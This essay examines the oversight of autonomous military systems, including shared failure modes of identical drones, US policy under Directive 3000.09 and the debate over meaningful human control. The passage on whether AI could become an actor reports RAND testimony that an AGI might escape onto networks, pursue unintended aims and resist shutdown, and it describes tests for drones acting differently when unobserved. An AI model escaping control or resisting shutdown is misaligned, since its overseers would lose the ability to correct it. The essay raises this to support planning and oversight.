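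Enemies can deceive both people and machines. A captain may believe a false distress call, though she may also notice that the caller's story doesn't fit. A system's predictable behaviour helps its operators, but Scharre warns of "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits that behaviour without breaking into the system. For example, if smugglers learn that the drones always turn for home when the link fails, they can jam the link before each crossing.

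### Speed

Machines can react to an incoming missile when people would be too slow, which is the best reason for giving them permission to fire. But speed also increases what Scharre calls damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. Damage potential also depends on the system's weapons and range, and on how long correction takes.

Scharre compares anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has many more chances to find a wrong target, but it destroys itself in its first strike. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had no missiles left. The same software error would therefore do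 very different amounts of harm in each weapon.

Human slowness is a safeguard. A captain who has fired on a ferry will probably see people in the water before she fires again. A drone may have fired its second missile by then, and the presence of survivors will not make it stop unless its software can recognise them.

### Forty officers and forty copies

The most important difference Scharre identifies between people and machines is that copies of one program are likely to share any flaw. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time, because different people may reach different conclusions in the same situation. Because of this difference, he wants armed forces to consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type in operation could do. If each of the forty patrol drones carries four missiles, a shared flaw puts 160 missiles at risk of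 misuse.

Suppose that a captain and a drone each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless boat for an attacker on any given day. One fleet has forty captains, who err independently. Another has forty drones that share a single flaw, and whatever triggers it affects all of them on the same day. The numbers are illustrative, and both cases are deliberately extreme.

| Over 30 days | Forty captains | Forty drones with one shared flaw |
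|---|---|---|
| Expected number of mistakes | 12 | 12 |
| Chance of a month without mistakes | Less than 0.001% | 74% |
| Chance of at least one day with five or more mistakes | About 0.15% | 26% |

The two fleets make the same number of mistakes on average, but the captains' mistakes are scattered through the month. A navy can investigate one mistake, apologise for it and warn the other captains. The drones will probably make no mistakes all month, but there is about a one in four chance that all forty will go wrong on the same day. A neighbouring state could easily mistake forty attacks in one day for the start of a war.

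Identical systems can all fail at once from the same fault, whereas a group of human pilots is unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Such a failure has already happened to aircraft, though not to autonomous weapons. Scharre reports that when eight F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. Testers had not found the fault, although the line's location was well known.

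Real drones' errors will rarely be as closely linked as those in the table, because each drone sees different boats from a different angle. The drones err together when something affects them all, such as fog, a software update or a change in the world since training. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives the example of new military uniforms, which can make it harder for software to recognise combatants. If a ferry company in the strait repainted its boats grey, a captain could hear about it on the radio, but every drone would still rely on training images of the old colour.

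People's errors aren't fully independent either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities separately write the same program, which decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Military officers attend the same schools and read the same intelligence reports. Their shared training makes a captain more predictable to her admiral, but it probably also makes her mistakes more like those of other captains.

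How much this matters depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If *n* people or programs make equally good estimates, and any two have errors with correlation *r*, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

fully independent estimates. With forty people and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about 4.5. With forty identical programs looking at the same picture, *r* is 1 and the answer is 1. Forty people are therefore worth far fewer than forty independent judges, but still several times more than forty copies.

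Buying software from different companies may not solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent ones. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, and the result may not hold for newer models or for tasks unlike forecasting elections, such as recognising boats.

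*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more alike their errors tended to be. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, though the companies have disclosed no direct connection between them. A difference in supplier is therefore weak evidence that two models will fail differently.

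Using several different programs can still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed an initial screening, and each of these ran a million test cases. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. But when three programs voted, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible trios made no mistakes.

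*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reported a less encouraging result. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The two results are compatible because a vote can be more accurate than the average voter but less accurate than the best one. Ron and colleagues compared their trios with the average program, while the legal benchmark compared its vote with the best model.

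Many of the shared failures in the coding experiment came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Different programs may likewise all misread a commander's vague order in the same way. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) sensibly recommends measuring how often different systems share an error, instead of assuming that systems with different labels will fail differently.

The same caution applies to using one AI system to check another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one model writes, defends and tests. If the model has a blind spot, it can introduce a flaw, fail to defend against it and never test for it. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many agents to run on a small number of similar ones. A navy could therefore run the targeting agent ashore and the program checking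 its work on the same model without noticing, since the two might have different names.

Enemies can also exploit shared flaws. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a single hostile input can make every agent built on one model fail together, and that their agreement can then look like reliability. An enemy who captures one patrol drone can test different tricks on it in private, then use the best one against the other 39. Varying the drones' routes and tactics would make them harder to exploit. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that simply instructing AI systems to vary what they do might reduce shared failures in cyber security. However, varying routes won't help if all the drones still misidentify a grey ferry as a warship.

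One advantage of copies is that once engineers find a flaw and fix it properly, they can fix it in all forty drones. An admiral who corrects one captain still has to talk to the other 39, and some of them will ignore the correction.

### Does existing doctrine already cover AI?

*The American Mind's Machines Under Command* argues that the armed forces already have the rules they need. A soldier at weapons free or weapons tight doesn't ask permission for every shot, because the commander has already made the main judgement by choosing the status. The article would apply the same method to machines. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, with few civilian ships nearby, a commander could set autonomous weapons to tight or free. In the middle of Tehran, the commander would set them to weapons hold. Each status would have "a name and an owner", so the public would know whom to hold responsible.

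This argument is strong because commanders already understand the system and would not have to invent rules during a crisis. Michael makes a similar case for mission command, but adds that trust takes time and shared experience, and that weapons with little human oversight need much more testing.

A weapons control status tells a unit when it may fire and assumes that the unit can identify its target. The safety of weapons tight therefore depends on how well a drone can tell a warship from a ferry. Even weapons hold permits self-defence, so a drone over Tehran would still have to judge whether someone was attacking it, unless its programmers removed that permission. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement, argues that armed forces now use AI in far more settings than they used earlier, more limited autonomous weapons. Forty drones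 under the same status may all rely on one program's judgement, whereas forty captains would each use their own.

### Is AI simply a weapon?

Filler thinks that whether a machine can have intent is the wrong question. The law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use. It has never required the weapon itself to have intent, and a rifle has none. If a commander can't understand how a system will behave in a particular setting, she shouldn't use it there, however advanced it is. A simpler system that she can predict may be a better choice.

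Filler's view leaves responsibility with people and gives commanders a test they can apply before launch. It doesn't always favour caution. He argues that a commander may be accepting avoidable harm if she rejects a more precise, tightly constrained AI system because it is less proven, and relies instead on a more predictable human process that is slower or less discriminating.

The difficulty is deciding how much the commander has to foresee. Scharre points out that a complex system may be predictable in most conditions even though nobody can confidently verify what it will do in all of them. An officer who launches a Harpy can foresee that it will attack a radar somewhere in the search area, but not which radar or what stands beside it. Many autonomous weapons pass Filler's test if the commander only has to foresee the type of target, but very few pass if she has to foresee the circumstances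 of each attack.

### Do people and machines now share agency?

Bode argues that treating AI as a tool at the bottom of a human hierarchy is misleading. People and machines shape each other's decisions, so she describes agency, the capacity to make choices and act, as distributed between them. How much each has depends on the arrangement. One reason agency shifts towards the machine is automation bias, people's tendency to trust a system's output over their own judgement, which grows stronger under pressure. Benjamin Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over* (2026), expects that losing agency to AI might feel like a convenience, with no dramatic moment when people notice the loss.

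Davidovic goes further, arguing that AI agents that combine battlefield data take over both initiative and interpretation. They choose what to investigate and when to consult a person, and they work out what orders and evidence mean. These choices largely explain why a force hits one target and not another. She proposes a minimum standard that human judgement must be a key part of the explanation for an attack, and argues that agents doing this work cannot meet it.

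She considers the objection that people already exercised judgement when they built and tested the agent. She replies that an agent which keeps changing its plans and memory can end up too far from their intentions for these to explain what it did. Another objection is that people can supervise the agent as it works. But it processes so much material that she thinks the supervisor would need another AI system, which would also have to interpret things.

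Davidovic's argument is persuasive about where decisions happen, but it doesn't by itself show that agents are worse than the people they replace. A commander already depends on intelligence officers to decide what she sees. She can question them, and they exercise human judgement, so they meet Davidovic's standard even when they are wrong. Someone who cares only about reducing civilian deaths would want to know whether agents or officers make fewer fatal mistakes, and Davidovic's paper doesn't measure that. Davidovic also acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents. For example, she found no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice command software has a language-model agent at its core.

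### Could AI become an actor in its own right?

Mitre (2025) of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks, might have enough autonomy to count as an independent actor on the world stage. It might escape onto computer networks, pursue aims that its designers never intended and resist attempts to switch it off. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drew on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. The other four problems were decisive new weapons, shifts in the balance of power, non-experts who could build weapons of mass destruction, and instability as countries race to develop AGI.

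The best reason to take this approach seriously is that every other approach assumes operators can shut the system down. A commander who thinks of AI only as a weapon may have a plan for a malfunction but none for a system that works against her attempts to stop it. Mitre wanted governments to plan for this, as they routinely do for other unlikely disasters. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times. Participants acted as senior members of the National Security Council and had to recommend a US government response.

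Mitre described a possibility, but his evidence can't show how likely it is. Calling AI an actor also lets commanders shift blame to it, a problem Filler would recognise. Planners can prepare for a system that resists them and avoid this problem by still holding the people who deployed it responsible.

These positions conflict partly because their supporters have different machines in mind. Weapons control statuses suit a ship-defence gun, and foreseeability is a good test for a homing missile. Davidovic's concerns apply mainly to agents in a headquarters, and Mitre's to systems much more capable than a patrol drone, especially those that can write software and access outside networks.

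### When a machine deserves initiative

Mission command rests on the idea that a subordinate should have initiative when she knows the situation better than her commander and shares the commander's purpose. Suppose a drone has lost its link and its orders no longer fit. The planner could have made it turn for home, or allowed it to choose what to do. Let *G* be the benefit of a good choice compared with turning for home, *L* the harm from a bad choice, and *e* the chance that the choice is bad. Initiative is worth granting if

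e < G / (G + L)

If a bad choice does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, the drone must choose badly less than once in 21 times to do more good than harm on average. If a bad choice could start a war and the harm is 1,000 times the good, the limit is about one in 1,000. A flaw shared by several drones increases the harm, because they may all make the same bad choice together.

The drone may well have better information than its operator about what is in front of it, since she can't see anything until the link returns. But she may have a better idea of what the scene means. For example, she might have heard that morning that the ferry company was repainting its boats. Better information also reduces bad choices only if the drone has the right goal, because it makes the drone more effective at pursuing a wrong goal too.

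Evidence that a machine shares the commander's purpose is harder to get. Grant asked Sherman for a plan, and an operator could ask an AI agent for one too. But language models are good at writing plausible plans, and an agent may replace its plan a minute later. Grant also knew Sherman well, so the plan was only part of his evidence.

A more useful check is to test the system in situations where the literal order and its purpose call for different actions. One example is the speedboats harassing a tanker outside the patrol's assigned channel, provided the developers have not trained the drone on that case. The result is more convincing if the right action would have earned less reward in training, because the drone could not then have chosen it by maximizing that reward.

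Planners can also compare what the drones do with and without a link. In the illustrative month, 60 sorties lose contact, and planners can use the onboard recordings to check whether those drones behaved differently from drones that met similar boats while someone was watching. Planners would have to repeat these checks after each software update and, for an agent that keeps a memory, vary what it remembers. Direct evidence of a model's goals would be better, but developers can't yet read those goals reliably from its internal workings.

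Familiarity with a system is a poor substitute for any of this. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of American troops who direct air strikes from the ground. The troops generally saw unmanned aircraft as riskier and less trustworthy than manned ones, but those with more experience of unmanned aircraft were more likely to prefer them. That experience may have taught them that the aircraft were reliable. But people can also come to trust a system only because nothing has gone wrong yet, and forty drones that shared a rare flaw would operate on many days without incident.

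Good results on these checks would show that a machine's actions fit the commander's purpose in the kinds of situation tested. An admiral can reasonably infer more about a captain, because she knows roughly how people think. A captain who has stopped at the border ten times probably understands why it matters, but a network may have done so because of something in the images that no person would notice. Planners therefore have good reason to grant machines initiative for particular kinds of decision, but little reason yet to grant it in general.

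### Which human safeguards carry over

The ratings below are judgements based on the comparison above. They apply to systems like the patrol drones and the headquarters agent, not to an AGI that resists its operators.

| Human safeguard | Does it work for an AI system? | What planners can do |
|---|---|---|
| A commander who answers for the result | Carries over | Name the commander before each mission |
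| Limits on place, time and weapons | Carries over | Put them in the software and, where possible, in the hardware |
| Permissions that expire on schedule | Carries over | Set the expiry before launch, so that it works without a link |
| Removal from duty | Carries over | Ground every copy, since the others may share the fault |
| Selection and a long service record | Needs a substitute | Test each version of the software |
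| Asking a subordinate to explain the plan | Needs a substitute | Use unfamiliar cases in which the order and the purpose conflict |
| Questioning a subordinate afterwards | Needs a substitute | Keep records of inputs, actions and rejected options |
| A second person who checks the decision | Needs a substitute if the checker is also AI | Use a person, or a system whose errors testers have shown to be different |
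| Officers who make different mistakes | Needs a substitute | Mix software, measure shared errors and limit how many copies can fire at once |
| Fear of punishment | None | Hold developers, suppliers and commanders to account, which does not deter the machine |
| A conscience that recognises an unforeseen crime | None | Program known prohibitions and keep people where they can refuse |

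## What current policy requires before an autonomous system is used

Before a commander can let a weapon act on its own, someone has to approve the weapon for that use. For American forces, most of the rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets out which weapons need approval from senior officials, what those officials must check, and what a weapon must do when an attack exceeds the limits its commander intended. It doesn't ban any kind of autonomous weapon.

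### Which weapons need senior approval

A planner first has to work out which category the patrol drone falls into, which depends on how she plans to use it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but "any fast boat with a gun on it" does not. A drone that may attack anything fitting that description is therefore autonomous, even if an operator wrote the description.

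The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons matters most when the communications link fails. Suppose an operator orders a drone to attack a particular speedboat and loses the link a second later. The drone is still semi-autonomous if it can attack only that boat, but it is autonomous if it may choose another after losing the first one in traffic. A planner can therefore move the drone from one category to the other just by changing what it is set to do when the link fails.

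Autonomous weapons need senior approval unless they are exempt, and most exemptions are for defence. The table applies the directive to the patrol drones. The examples are interpretations, and a Pentagon lawyer might disagree with some.

| What the drone may do | Category | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only a boat that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Not needed, if the drone has no autonomous mode |
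| Stop a rush of explosive drone boats heading for a crewed warship, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed |
| Defend another patrol drone against an uncrewed boat, while an operator can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Not needed |
| Jam a boat's electronics without using physical force | Autonomous | Not needed |
| Attack any boat that matches a description | Autonomous | Needed before development and again before fielding |

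The two operator-supervised cases are hard to apply to a drone with an unreliable radio. An operator-supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The directive has no rule on whether a drone still qualifies if its link fails in one sortie out of twenty. A cautious planner would have the defensive mode switch off whenever the link drops, or seek approval for that mode.

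The directive does not apply to mines, unarmed platforms or cyber weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, then the director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained that other policies already governed cyber systems. The directive also does not cover the targeting agent at headquarters. But if the agent's recommendations went straight to a drone, no operator would have selected the target, and the drone would be working as an autonomous weapon.

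### What the senior reviewers check

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it at the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use, so a navy that used one to patrol a strait would need the second review even if it called the patrol an experiment.

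The first review mostly concerns designs and plans. Officials check, for example, whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The second review requires operators to have shown that they can exercise judgment with the system as built, and engineers to have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. There must also be a way to notice changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that could make it fail, such as the ferry company's grey paint.

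Approval covers a weapon for particular missions, targets and surroundings. If these change substantially, or if the algorithms or the enemy's likely countermeasures do, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Approval to patrol an open strait therefore may not cover a crowded harbour. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", which is a problem for software that changes often. Twenty small updates could produce a very different drone without any of them triggering a review, so planners should compare each new version with both the approved version and the previous one.

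The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't remove the separate requirements for testing, human judgment and legal review.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been through them. There are good reasons for secrecy about particular weapons, but it also keeps the public from knowing whether officials have ever rejected one.

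The directive requires both reviews to check for consistency with the Pentagon's responsible-AI policies, but the work supporting those policies shows signs of weakness. KJZZ reported that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The office that helps teach those tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

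### Human judgment and the limits of an engagement

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate," so the word can cover both a pilot who approves one missile and a ship's crew who switch on a defensive gun for the afternoon.

Many people, including some in the Pentagon, have read its directive on autonomous weapons as requiring a person in the loop. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". A defence official has since made a similar claim, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive doesn't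 support this reading, because it sets out how officials can approve weapons that engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon may still keep a person in the loop in practice, but a planner can't rely on the directive to guarantee one.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose the commander allows each attack five minutes inside a box three miles across. The drone loses its link in the second minute of an attack and detects the boat leaving the box in the fourth. Because it has lost its link, it can't get an operator's input and must end the attack.

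This partly determines the fallback state, since a drone that is out of contact and at the edge of its limits may not continue attacking. But the commander chooses the limits, and a limit of twelve hours over the whole strait might satisfy the rule as well as a tighter one would. An area limit also depends on the drone's navigation, and an enemy who spoofs satellite signals could make a drone that has left the area register as still inside it. An onboard clock is harder to spoof, so planners should set a time limit even where an area limit seems sufficient.

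### The update that the White House ordered

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, 2026, or until September 3, to update the directive. It does not appear to have published an update by early December, so it may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it hasn't released. The 2023 edition is therefore the latest that the public can read, and planners should check for a newer one before each deployment.

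The White House also ordered an annual review of the directive, which CSIS describes as its first fixed revision cycle. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the 2023 edition was the first major update in more than ten years. Annual reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, though the rules could change between the first and second reviews of a weapon that takes five years to develop. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never be public.

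The memorandum cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden agencies to use AI to remove people from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Cancelling it removes a written prohibition but doesn't authorise anyone to give those decisions to a machine. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put a ban on AI-initiated nuclear launches into law.

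The same draft would specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system would need fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, the Arms Control Association reports. It would also have to supply monitoring data and record how it selected targets. For the patrol drones, compliance would depend largely on how the Pentagon interpreted "fail-safe". A drone that returns to base when its link fails might comply, but one that keeps searching for targets probably would not. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

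Hegseth also plans a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the forces' scattered drone programmes, with an initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command was still a proposal when National Law Review published *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and some of the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants for it may require legislation.

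### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what American forces attack. The document isn't classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, so its contents are publicly known only through a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

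Under the present arrangement in the strait, an officer would order an attack and the drone would carry it out. Under the future one, software might pick the boat, choose the drone and start the attack while the officer watched. She could still intervene, but the attack would go ahead if she did nothing, even if that was because she was distracted or slow.

The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix says automation cannot replace human thinking. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could prevent mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

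The Pentagon responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the statement describes present practice and the chapter describes the future. But the Pentagon did not say which decisions count as critical, or whether the assurance will hold once AI starts initiating actions. The chapter's forecast does not replace approval under Directive 3000.09, so it does not authorize planners to let a drone start an attack.

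### British and NATO rules

British policy is similar to American policy. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. That involvement can mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the policy does not require a person to approve each attack either. A later directive, JSP 936 (2024), requires defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for their use of AI.

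American planners can look up which category of weapon a drone belongs to, but Britain has not adopted an official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee criticised this in *Proceed with Caution* (2023), arguing that the government needed a definition to make meaningful policy.

NATO has principles for AI but no approval process of its own. Its 2021 AI strategy lists lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. Governability means that people must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and the Pentagon's AI principles require almost exactly the same thing. Each member decides which weapons its forces may use. If American and British drones patrolled the strait together, the NATO commander would need to know what each government had approved, just as she would need to know each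 government's national caveats for crewed ships.

### Meaningful human control

Critics think "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows too much. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, warned that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013.

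The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave "meaningful human control" a more exact meaning in 2018. They set two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve each shot. First, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, including moral ones. A drone that kept firing at a sinking boat because its software couldn't recognise survivors would fail this condition. Second, it must be possible to trace what the system did to at least one person who understood its abilities and their own responsibility for it. An officer who launched the drone without knowing what it could mistake for a warship would not qualify.

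The legal case for human control starts from the law of war, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. But the user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. A user who doesn't know that a ferry will be beside the target can't weigh the harm to its passengers. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

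The United States objected to the phrase in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that control and judgment differ. An operator may control every step of an attack but exercise almost no judgment if she reflexively approves whatever the machine recommends. A homing missile reduces a person's control by steering itself, and may hit the intended target more reliably as a result. The United States also argued that no single level of human involvement suits every weapon.

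These are good objections to requiring *more* control in every case. They are weaker against *meaningful* control, because its supporters added the adjective partly to rule out an operator who presses a button without thinking. The larger disagreement is over who decides which weapons are allowed. American policy lets officials approve any lawful weapon if they are satisfied with the safeguards, whereas campaigners want a treaty that bans some weapons regardless of officials' judgment. The two sides are closer on the remaining weapons than their slogans suggest. The ICRC would limit how long a weapon operates and over what area, and Directive 3000.09 already requires such limits, though it lets the commander set them.

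States tried to agree on rules for autonomous weapons in November 2026 at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

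The conference agreed that a group of government experts would develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Nothing has changed yet for planners, because the law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others and no treaty deals with them specifically.

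### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI suppliers can also set limits on how their products are used. Anthropic supplies AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. In early 2026, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using the tools for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association called "unprecedented coercive actions", including the supply-chain designation that Anthropic has challenged in court.

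Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a government but not a software company, and that a commander needs to know a tool will work when she needs it. But a lawful use can still be a bad idea with a particular model, and the supplier may know more than anyone else about how that model fails.

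The two sides were also arguing about the term "fully autonomous", which Directive 3000.09 neither defines nor uses as a category. Its categories include autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons. If a drone loses its link and then attacks a boat that an operator had already chosen, it might look fully autonomous to a supplier and semi-autonomous to the Pentagon. Planners who use commercial models should get the supplier's written agreement on specific cases like this one before the patrol starts.

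### Legal weapons review

States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined the protocol, and the United States, which has not, reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior approval.

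Lawyers reviewing a weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For a drone that chooses its own targets, the last answer depends heavily on who else is in the area, while for a rifle it hardly depends on location.

Suppose a drone correctly classifies 99 per cent of attacking boats and 99 per cent of harmless ones. In a peacetime month, 1,000 boats pass and 5 of them are attackers. The drone flags about 15 boats as attackers, and 10 of those are harmless. In a war zone where half of the 1,000 boats are attackers, it flags about 500, and only 5 are harmless. A weapon with the same accuracy could therefore be reasonable to use in the war zone and indiscriminate in peacetime. A useful legal review of the drone has to state the conditions it assumed, and the commander has to check that they still hold.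 Even then, the review establishes only that forces can use the weapon lawfully, and someone must still judge whether each attack is lawful.

Hegseth is pressing for faster reviews of some weapons. A memorandum he signed in September 2026 says lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer, but it is enough for software that recognises targets only if the information includes good test results from places like the one where forces will use it. Planners should also check that they have the "corrected copy" of the guidance that Hegseth later issued, as reported in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

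### Who answers for an attack that nobody foresaw?

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that her subordinates commit. The International Criminal Court's version for military commanders requires that she had effective control over the subordinates, that she knew of the crimes or should have known in the circumstances, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine can apply when a technician deletes a hospital from the drones' list of protected places. A drone can't commit a crime, so if one hits the hospital, a court would have to look at the commander's own decision to launch it.

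The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be wrong to use weapons that really make their own choices. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and that in some cases nobody could fairly be blamed for what such a weapon does. In his view, the programmers are not to blame if they warned that the weapon might choose wrong targets, the commander is not to blame if she could not have predicted the choice it made, and blaming the machine is pointless because nobody can punish it. Writers on the subject call this problem a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

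One reply is that a commander can foresee the risk of a mistake without foreseeing the particular mistake. Suppose each drone sortie has an independent one in 10,000 chance of an unintended attack. Over 1,200 sorties, the chance of at least one such attack is about 11 per cent. The commander can't know which boat the drone will hit, but she has accepted that risk, and it is fair to ask her whether the patrol was worth it. This reply works only if she has a decent estimate of the risk, and with new software she may not.

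In 2016, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a stated load, and society accepts that a well-built bridge might still collapse in an extraordinary storm. Similarly, a weapon's rare mistake may be nobody's fault if officials set a reasonable failure rate and the makers meet it, but someone is to blame if the rate was too high or the makers missed it. The comparison helps in deciding whom to blame, but it leaves out that people who use a bridge benefit from it. The ferry's passengers get nothing from the drone and never agreed to its failure rate.

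People also cause deaths in war that nobody is punished for. The United States did not court-martial anyone after the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability. A state can compensate victims for a drone's mistake in the same way, whether or not anyone was at fault. Sparrow might answer that money can't replace having someone responsible, and many bereaved families would agree.

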